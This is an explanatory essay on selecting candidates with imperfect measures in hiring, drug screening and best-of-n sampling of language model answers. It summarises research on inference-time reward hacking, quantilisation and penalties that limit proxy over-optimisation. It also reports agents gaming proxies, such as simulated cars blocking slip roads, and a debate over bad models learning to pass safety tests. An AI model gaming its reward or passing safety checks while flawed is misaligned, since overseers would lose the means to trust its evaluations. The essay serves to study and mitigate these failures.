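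The firm should demand a higher average from a manager who is more biased or less perceptive, but it often won't know how biased or perceptive its manager is. Frankel finds conditions under which a minimum average is still the best rule. Managers with strong biases or a lot of private information then hire groups that just meet the minimum, while those with little of either choose to stay above it. The model leaves out the effort of interviewing, which a manager might not make if the rule left her little room to use her impressions.

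### Drug screening

Drug companies have pursued more candidates on a very large scale. According to figures that Scannell and Bosley quote, new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and automation has cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, and most of that cost comes from drugs that fail.

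To see how this could happen, Scannell and Bosley built a model in which compounds' scores and true values follow bell curves. A compound goes forward if its score is above one threshold and counts as a success if its true value is above another. They varied the screen's validity and the number of compounds screened. Over much of the range they examined, changing the validity by 0.1 altered the success rate more than changing the number of compounds tenfold. They suspect that many people in the industry would consider a difference of 0.1 small or be unable to detect it.

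The table shows results from the same kind of model, assuming one compound in a hundred would succeed. Each entry is the share of chosen compounds that succeed.

| Validity | Keeping 1 in 1,000 | Keeping 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

At a validity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in volume helps as much as raising validity by 0.1. At a validity of 0.2, the extra volume adds about one percentage point, while the extra validity adds about four. A company that made its screens ten times faster while their validity fell from 0.3 to 0.2 would have more failures than before.

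Scannell and Bosley suggest that something like this happened to the whole industry. A laboratory model that predicts well leads to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases that still lack them, where the models are worse. They also think companies were too enthusiastic about tests on isolated molecules, partly because managers can count compounds more easily than they can judge validity. In the decades after the Second World War, researchers tried few compounds but often observed the effects directly in patients.

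This is a hypothesis, and the model shows only that a modest loss of validity would be enough to explain the decline. Nobody has measured the average validity of drug screens over time. Measuring it would be hard because a company cannot give thousands of untested compounds to people to find out what its screens got wrong. Scannell and Bosley propose calibrating screens on diseases that already have approved drugs. Until that is done, they suggest that experienced scientists trust their own judgment of which screening models predict well, even if that means screening a tenth as many compounds.

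### How valid hiring tests are

Employers have better data, from about a century of studies comparing test results with later job performance. These studies can only include people the employer hired, which usually makes a test look less valid than it is, so researchers correct their figures upward.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that the usual corrections were much too large. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired falls to 60% of its original value, and researchers need to raise the observed validity by about 67%. But in many studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees who had been hired another way, such as by interview. Selection then narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that the two methods correlate.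 If the correlation is 0.5 or less, the spread usually stays above 90% of its original value, and the correction should generally be under 10%. Reviewers had typically taken a large correction from studies where employers hired on the test and applied it to both kinds of study.

With smaller corrections, average validities were 0.10 to 0.20 lower than earlier reviews had reported. Most of the highly ranked methods still ranked high, and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, came first. Other psychologists have called the revision premature because it depends on several judgments about when not to correct, so the exact figures remain in dispute.

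An error of this size changes how many applicants an employer needs. If she believes her test has a validity of 0.5, she expects a hire 0.77 standard deviations above average from ten applicants. If the validity is really 0.4, she needs 23 applicants to expect the same result, and if it is 0.3, she needs nearly 120.

The studies that Sackett and colleagues review also suggest that combining hiring methods is a cheaper remedy than recruiting more applicants, because different methods overlap fairly little. One earlier review put the correlation between structured interviews and cognitive ability tests at 0.30. If two methods with that correlation each have a validity of 0.4, their average has a validity of about 0.50.

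### More answers or more checking

With language models, generating candidates and measuring them both use computing time. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied how to divide that time between the two, using public collections of answers to mathematics, science and programming problems.

One experiment used eight language models to judge whether answers were right. A randomly chosen model made each check, and an answer passed if most of its checks were favourable. On MATH-500, the set of competition problems, increasing the number of checks per answer from one to nine made almost no difference. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same increase raised the share of correct final answers by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

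More checks helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, where the judges tended to repeat the same errors. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers, so asking more judges mostly confirmed the mistake. Nine checks raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling on accuracy depends on the ratio of right-answer acceptance to wrong-answer acceptance, which fell slightly. On GPQA, the judges accepted wrong answers a quarter less often and right ones 7% more often, so the ratio improved.

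Even on GPQA, checking each answer nine times was a bad use of a fixed budget. Iyengar counted a check the same as a new answer, and nine checks per answer did 3.8 points worse on average than the best split. Generating as many answers as possible and checking each once did 2.6 points worse. On MATH-500, one check per answer was nearly optimal.

Other simple rules also failed in some cases. "Always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on one set of mathematics problems because, when the budget was small, a single answer from the strong model exceeded it. Three answers from a weaker model would have solved 36% of the problems. On a set of real software faults, rejecting doubtful repairs lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one attempt, because the check rejected some correct repairs and there were no others to use instead. With four or more attempts, a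 strict check was worthwhile.

Iyengar's alternative is to run a small pilot, in which someone labels a few dozen answers per question as right or wrong, and to use it to predict the result of each possible division. On questions outside the pilot, the best version of this method for each setting came within 0.8 points of the best division, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. On the software faults, a version that assumed the checker was equally accurate on every task lost 2.4 points, nearly as much as a fixed rule. Some of the checkers were simulated, and the method works only if the pilot resembles the later questions and answers.

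### When to buy candidates, and where

When the pool is very small, adding candidates helps more than improving the measure. Even with a perfect test, an employer choosing between two applicants can expect a hire only 0.56 standard deviations above average. If she chooses among twenty using a test with a validity of 0.5, she can expect a hire 0.93 standard deviations above average.

More candidates are also the better choice when the measure is already good, or when all its remaining error repeats across measurements and no different measure is available. They help far more if quality is heavy-tailed and the errors are not. If the chance that a candidate's quality exceeds x is 1/x³, ten times as many candidates make the best one about 2.15 times as good, whether the pool grows from ten to a hundred or from a thousand to ten thousand. An investor looking for a rare, enormous success should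 therefore see many proposals, provided that she can recognise the exceptional ones. But if the score has a ceiling, candidates beyond the first few dozen may add nothing, and if very strict selection lowers quality, selecting less strictly may work better.

A better source of candidates can help more than either a larger pool or a better measure. At n = 1,000 and r = 0.5, recruiting from a group whose average quality is 0.3 standard deviations higher helps about as much as having ten times the applicants, and the benefit doesn't shrink as the pool grows. A more varied source also helps. If the spread of quality doubles while the test's errors stay the same size, validity rises from 0.5 to 0.76 and the gain from selection triples.

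Scannell and Bosley's formula for the odds of success in drug screening multiplies the odds in the starting collection by the ratio of true to false positive rates at each stage. Doubling the starting odds therefore improves the odds of success as much as halving the false positive rate of one screen.

It can be hard to know which source of candidates is better. James (1966), in *Selection from one of several populations*, compared choosing founding stock from one flock that an animal breeder believes is superior with choosing the best animals from several flocks. James tentatively favoured using several flocks, assuming that differences between the flocks' averages are not large compared with the genetic variation within them.

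Different language models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from mixing their outputs. For one pair of models in Iyengar's data, mixing would have gained five points if their failures had been independent, but it gained only 1.6.

A better source can also make the old test less accurate. Across 17 models that wrote programs for HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for one of the weakest models to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Far more of the stronger model's programs are still correct, but a developer who switches to it and still assumes the old false positive rate will overestimate how many accepted programs work. Iyengar therefore advises measuring the test's accuracy again whenever the source changes.

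## Selecting less hard on purpose

A selector who cannot improve her measure or her source of candidates can still decide how strictly to select. If scores are equally reliable and their errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, selecting less strictly only lowers quality. It can help if a few scores are badly wrong or if candidates can inflate their scores. To select less strictly, she can consider fewer candidates, choose at random among the top scorers, or limit how much selection changes each candidate's chances.

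### Stopping at a chosen n

The simplest rule is to fix n in advance and keep the top scorer. With bell-curve errors and r = 0.5, an employer who tests 50 applicants instead of 1,000 saves 950 tests and gives up half a standard deviation of expected quality (1.12 instead of 1.62).

The winning score cannot tell her where to stop, because on average it rises with n whether or not quality does. She needs some measurements of quality itself. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe a way to use them, which they call HedgeTune. A developer collects answers for which she knows both the score and the true quality, and converts each score to its percentile u, from 0 to 1. Averaging the measured qualities with the best-of-n weights, n × uⁿ⁻¹, then estimates the winner's expected quality at any n. HedgeTune looks for the n at which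 this estimate stops rising, where

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and Q(u) is the average quality at percentile u. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 50, the boundary is the 98th percentile. Raising n slightly takes probability from answers below that point and gives it to the top 2%, which helps only if the answers that gain are better than those that lose.

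A random sample of answers is an inefficient way to learn about the top 2%. By the usual formula for weighted averages, a developer learns about as much about best-of-n from M randomly chosen answers as from M(2n − 1)/n² winners. At n = 100, a thousand measured answers provide about as much information as twenty winners, so running best-of-100 twenty times and measuring only the winners takes far fewer measurements. In the pool with the exhausted examiner, where the winner's expected quality is 1.34 at n = 50 and 0.24 at n = 1,000, measuring about fifteen winners at each size would be enough to see the difference. This compares only sizes the selector has tried, so it doesn't require predicting the result at an untested n.

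Expected quality has at most one turning point as n grows if average quality turns at most once as the score rises, for example when it rises up to some score and falls beyond it. A search over n then can't settle on the wrong peak. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose answers are right only if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The accuracy of best-of-n is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45 and rises again to 99% at n = 5,000.

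*Soft best-of-n*, a variant of best-of-n, draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λU), where U is the answer's score. At λ = 0 every answer has an equal chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the one at which score and quality are uncorrelated among the answers the rule selects.

Khalaf and colleagues tested these rules in two experiments. In the first, a small language model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt. The researchers set true quality equal to the proxy score, except among the top scorers, where they made quality fall as the score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. Because the researchers built in the fall in quality, this experiment tests the remedy but not whether the problem occurs.

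The second experiment followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design, with a gold model and smaller proxies. It used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the training preferences to imitate disagreement between human judges. Where quality rose and then fell as n increased, they could find the best n, and soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the peak without the later decline. With some proxies, any selection reduced quality, so the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

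### Drawing from the top fraction

*Quantilisation* keeps the large pool, but instead of taking the highest-scoring candidate, the selector ranks the candidates by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it for AI systems in a paper summarised in *New paper* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked. She was concerned that a system told to make money on the stock market might crash the market in the process, because its score didn't account for crashes.

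Let γ(a) be the probability of getting candidate a in an unselected draw, and let c(a) be some harm that the score leaves out, which is never negative. A quantiliser gives each candidate in the top fraction a probability of γ(a)/q and everyone else zero. Its expected harm is therefore

(1/q) × (sum of γ(a) × c(a) over the top fraction) ≤ (1/q) × (average harm of an unselected draw).

If the selector draws from the top 10%, expected harm is at most ten times that of an unselected draw, and at most a hundred times if she draws from the top 1%. These limits hold however harm and score are related, even if she doesn't know which candidates are harmful.

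Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no candidate more than n times as likely, but the quantiliser gets higher average scores for the same limit on harm. If scores are normally distributed, a random member of the top 1% scores 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on average, while the best of a hundred scores 2.51. *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no rule with the same limit can do better. If no candidate may become more than 1/q times as likely, the average score is highest when the best candidates are raised to that limit, starting from the top, until their probabilities add up to 1.

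Taylor also proves that no other rule offers a better guarantee against harm for a given limit. If a rule makes some candidate t times as likely, all the harm might come from that candidate, and expected harm would then be t times the average. A rule that always picks one particular candidate may have no useful limit. According to the essay, this includes a selector who subtracts a penalty for unusual candidates from the score and then takes the maximum, because she still picks a single winner.

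To choose q, the selector needs an estimate of k, the average hidden harm of an unselected draw. Suppose true quality is the score minus the harm, scores follow a bell curve, and k is 0.05 standard deviations of score. Her guaranteed quality is then the average score of the top fraction q, minus k/q. This is 1.15 at q = 20%, 1.26 at 10%, 1.06 at 5% and −2.3 at 1%, so she should draw from about the top tenth.

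The guarantee depends on what the score leaves out, and *when to use quantilization* considers other assumptions about this. If hidden losses cannot exceed some known amount, taking the top scorer may be best, because the worst case is the same for every candidate. If the score leaves out both unlimited losses and unlimited benefits, only an unselected draw has a guarantee, since a quantiliser might keep the losses and discard the benefits that had balanced them. An unselected draw is also best if scores hardly differ, because selection then risks harm for almost no gain. The essay concludes that it is still unclear whether important tasks fit Taylor's assumption.

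MIRI mentions two further weaknesses. The result depends strongly on the starting distribution γ, and quantilisers do badly in repeated games. For example, if only one particular combination of ten choices causes harm, and the selector draws each choice from the top tenth of options, that combination can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under γ.

### Lotteries above a threshold

A selector can also set a pass mark and draw lots among everyone who passes. This is quantilisation with a fixed score instead of a fixed fraction. Some research funders do something similar. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots among eligible proposals in one of its schemes, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when reviewers cannot choose between proposals near the cut-off.

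A lottery near the cut-off lowers average quality only slightly, even if reviewers' scores are sound. Suppose a funder has money for 10% of proposals, and scores correlate with quality at r = 0.5. If it funds the top 10%, their average quality is 0.88 standard deviations above the mean of all proposals. If it instead funds the top 5% outright and picks the other half of its grants at random from the next 10%, the average falls to 0.84. If it picks all its grants at random from the top 20%, the average falls to 0.70.

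This arithmetic shows only that a limited lottery would do little damage, not that lotteries fund better research. Lotteries also make it easier to find out how good the reviewers are. A funder that always takes the highest scores never sees what the proposals just below the line would have produced. If it funds proposals at random across a wider range of scores, it can check whether the higher-scoring ones turn out better.

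A threshold also changes how people prepare. In the discussion of *when to use quantilization*, one commenter considers teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results. Teaching to the test raises results but reduces learning. If pay rises with every extra mark, all teachers have a reason to do it. If they instead get a single bonus for passing a suitable threshold, good teachers who care about learning can expect to pass without teaching to the test, and only weak teachers still need to do it. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, candidates inflate their scores less when extra marks earn them less, although a threshold concentrates the remaining incentive on people near it.

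The essay replies that the quantiliser's guarantee may not hold here. The guarantee limits expected hidden harm to 1/q times the average, but that average may grow if teachers fake their results as much as they can. An employer who measured k before announcing her rule would then be using the wrong number.

### Limiting the shift in probabilities

Quantilisation limits the largest increase in any candidate's probability, while other rules limit an average over candidates, such as the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². If a selection rule makes a candidate w times as likely as an unselected draw does, χ² is the average of w² over unselected candidates, minus 1. It is zero for an unselected draw and (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, for best-of-n.

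This quantity limits how much error a selector can pick up. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score over unselected candidates. The average error of the selected candidate is the average of w × X, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, it is at most

ε × √(1 + χ²).

For best-of-200, that is about ten times ε, whatever the shape of the errors and however they depend on quality.

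Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this approach to ask what a language model's user can guarantee from a proxy if she knows only its mean squared error. They compare her result with that of any better method of answering. C, the average of w² for that method, is large if the method favours answers that the model rarely gives. They prove that no rule for choosing among sampled answers can always come closer to the method's quality than about ¼ × ε × √C.

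Best-of-n cannot reach this limit in general, even with the ideal n. One part of its shortfall shrinks roughly as C/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. Another part can grow as ε√n, because more draws are also more likely to include an answer that the proxy overrates. The n that best balances the two leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a proxy with ε = 0.001 could leave the user 0.01 below the rival, when 0.001 should be achievable. This happens because n controls both how widely the user searches and how much she relies on the score.

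Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method that maximises the average score minus a penalty, β, on the chi-squared divergence. (They use half of χ² as defined above.) The solution gives each answer a weight of

w = max(0, (U − λ)/β),

where λ is a cut-off chosen so that the weights average 1. Answers below the cut-off have no chance, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. In practice, the user draws and scores N answers to find λ. She then draws new answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If she accepts none of them, she returns one more answer without selecting.

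Suppose scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8, the best possible answer has a weight of 10, and the selected answer scores 0.933 on average. The table compares this rule with three others that reach the same average score. *Exponential weighting*, which multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(score/β) for some β, is the best rule under a KL penalty.

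| Rule | Largest weight w | Average of w² | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the top 13.3% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.01 |
| Chi-squared weighting | 10 | 6.7 | 1.80 |
| Best-of-14 | 14 | 7.3 | 1.71 |
| Exponential weighting | 15 | 7.5 | 1.71 |

The first, second and fourth rules each achieve the smallest value of the quantity they limit, so the choice between them depends on what the selector knows. The quantiliser is the natural choice for a selector who has an estimate of average hidden harm, while one who has an estimate of mean squared error has reason to prefer chi-squared weighting.

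These differences look small because the scores have a maximum, but they can be enormous when scores are heavy-tailed. In the earlier power-law example, a model raised its average score by 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Its chi-squared divergence was about 100,000, because it had made the high-scoring answers ten million times as likely. A chi-squared penalty would therefore prevent this exploit. The penalty works as long as the scores have a finite variance, since the average score can then rise by at most √χ² standard deviations.

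Huang and colleagues prove that their method comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if the user sets β well. For a fixed β, drawing more answers never lowers quality below the guaranteed level, although quality can still fall if it started above that level. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. With the new method, accuracy levelled off because the average proxy score stopped rising too.

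Sriraman and Block point out that in most of Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with the best n either gave better answers than the chi-squared method or needed fewer samples. Huang and colleagues' own theory also implies that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal when answers are only right or wrong. Sriraman and Block prove that, judged by win rate, the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than their own alternative, which penalises only the part of an answer's probability that exceeds M times its original probability. This penalty is close to the quantiliser's limit, with M in place of 1/q. The win rate of their method also does not decline as n grows. A user who can measure the quality of some winners may therefore gain little from a method more complicated than best-of-n. The stronger reason to use one is that it does less damage when she has set n too high.

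### A guarantee from the correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the validity r. Measure both score and quality in standard deviations from their averages. The score then equals r × V plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with V and has variance 1 − r². Selection can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Subtracting this from the gain in score and dividing by r gives

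gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

A selector who knows r can calculate the right-hand side without observing quality. If the result is positive, selection has improved on an unselected draw, regardless of the tails of the errors or how the remainder depends on quality.

However, the guarantee is weak for ordinary tests. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the selector uses best-of-n. At r = 0.5, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.14 standard deviations when n = 3 and disappears at n = 6. At r = 0.9, it peaks at about 0.71 near n = 10 and disappears before n = 60. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the actual gain at r = 0.9 and n = 10 is 1.39, and it keeps growing as n increases. An employer who insisted on the guarantee would therefore hardly select at all with a typical hiring test.

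Laidlaw and colleagues use the formula to train AI systems that take many actions in a row. They add a penalty proportional to √χ², whose size also depends on √(1 − r²), so a more valid proxy gets a smaller penalty. They measure the divergence over the situations a system gets into as well as the actions it takes there, because small changes in behaviour can add up. In one simulation, a system controls a diabetic patient's insulin using a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal, but it eventually leaves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

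The table shows the true reward in five simulated tasks, where higher is better. The first column shows the reward for the original behaviour, before any optimisation. The figures are medians of five runs, and the researchers report results for the best penalty size they tried.

| Task | Original | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
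| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, the result was worse than the original behaviour every time. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that vehicles already on the motorway could go faster. The chi-squared penalty prevented such failures, and it recovered most of the possible gain in some tasks but little in the pandemic task. A KL penalty on the actions alone did not improve on the original behaviour in the insulin task and barely improved on it in the pandemic task. For chatbots that give single answers, where situations and actions are equivalent, the KL penalty was nearly as good as the chi-squared penalty (16.8 compared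 with 16.9).

The researchers chose the best penalty by looking at the true reward, so a developer who cannot observe that reward may do worse. But they found that the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of sizes, which makes a bad choice less likely.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much capability to allow an agent that pursues a fixed proxy for what its designer wants. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one acting without any information, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of detail about her preferences. Its "Goldilocks' Law" adds that a constrained agent can do better than one without information, however little detail the designer supplies. In the theorem, the constraint is a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to an uninformed choice.

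The theorem's positive result holds because, under slight pressure λ, expected quality changes by about λ times the covariance between score and quality among the starting choices. If that covariance is positive, a small enough λ must raise expected quality. The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It doesn't show how to find them or how large the gain is, and the gain may be tiny. The negative result depends on stronger assumptions, including that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at least of those outside its group. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capability also limits how much good it can do, and suggest that agents should keep learning what people want as they work.

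### Keeping a measure in reserve

All these rules need information about quality that the score does not provide. One way to get it is to check the winners with a second measure that was not used to select them.

Suppose the employer has two tests, each with r = 0.5, and their errors are independent. If she chooses from a thousand applicants by their average score, her hire has an expected quality of 2.05 standard deviations. If she uses only the first test, this drops to 1.62, but she can then use the second to get an unbiased estimate of her hires' quality. In the normal model, they should average 1.62 on it, in units of quality. Over fifty hires, the standard error of that average is about 0.27, so an average of 0.5 would be strong evidence that the first test's errors are not what she assumed. She gives up less quality overall if she withholds the second test in only a fraction of her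 decisions.

The check works only if the second test does not share the first one's defects, and only while she doesn't use it to select. If she tries several values of n and keeps the one whose winners do best on the second test, she is selecting by that test too. With five values and plenty of winners, the resulting bias is small, but it grows if she keeps adjusting her method until the check comes out well.

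AI safety researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this principle to tests of whether a model is safe or honest. Some would never train a model to pass such a test, and would use it only to discard models that fail. They worry that a bad model that fails may need only a small change to become a bad model that passes. Others answer that training on the test may also produce more good models, and that a developer who can make only one or two attempts has little use for a test that mainly leads her to discard a model and start again.

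By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is good are the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the good models' pass rate to the bad models' pass rate. Suppose 20% of models are good, and the test passes 90% of good ones and 10% of bad ones. A model that passes is then 69% likely to be good, and the developer needs about four attempts on average to get a passing model. If training on the test lets bad models pass as often as good ones, the test becomes useless for selection. Training on the test is still better than only selecting with it if training raises the share of good models above 69%, so neither approach is better in every case.

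Discarding models until one passes is less reliable when the attempts share an approach, as they usually do. Suppose the developer uses the same test and thinks her approach is equally likely to produce good models half the time or never. A model that passes on the first attempt is 75% likely to be good. One that passes after five failures is only about 19% likely to be good, because the failures are evidence that the approach never works. The test is more useful to her if she also treats failures as a reason to change her approach.

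### When restraint pays

The table compares the expected quality of the hire, in standard deviations, under restrained and full selection from a thousand applicants. The flaws are the ones that lowered quality in earlier examples, and the figures are approximate.

| Errors in the test | Top scorer of 1,000 | Top scorer of 50 | Random draw from top 20 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, r = 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
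| Same, but 1 in 1,000 has seen the answers | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Same, but scores above 3 mean nothing | 0.37 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Bell curve, r = 0.71 | 2.29 | 1.59 | 1.71 |
| Same, but 1 in 100 is badly measured | 0.24 | 1.34 | 1.45 |

Drawing lots among the top twenty lowers quality by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations when the test is sound, and raises it by 0.6 to 1.2 when the test has one of the three flaws. An employer should therefore draw lots if she thinks a flaw is at least 30% to 40% likely, depending on the flaw. In every row, the random draw does slightly better than stopping at fifty, but it needs twenty times as many tests. If a score has a ceiling, as with evenly spread quality and exponential errors, all three methods give practically the same quality, and the employer should choose the cheapest.

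Getting more information about the errors usually works better than selecting less hard, which is for flaws that the employer can neither locate nor measure again. If she can have the top twenty papers marked again, the expected quality in the last row is about 2.4, compared with 1.45 from drawing lots. If she knows that scores above 3 mean nothing, she can exclude those applicants and hire the best of the rest, with an expected quality of about 1.4.

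Some flaws can be detected from the scores alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand applicants should score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a top score ten standard deviations above it, using the standard deviation of the ordinary scores, suggests heavy tails. But where scores above 3 mean nothing, the scores follow a perfect bell curve, and detecting the flaw requires information about quality.

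Someone choosing among applicants mainly needs to know how often a worthless one gets a top score. If a fraction f of the pool is worthless but scores at the top, picking the highest scorer of n applicants selects one of them with a probability of about n × f, as long as that number is small. Picking at random from the top fraction q selects one with a probability of f/q. To keep the risk at 5% when picking the highest scorer of a thousand, f must be below about 1 in 20,000. Being 95% confident that f is that low would require checking 60,000 random applicants and finding none who are worthless but score at the top. Checking the winners of sixty separate rounds of a thousand applicants, and finding them all sound, would give the same confidence that the risk is below 5%.
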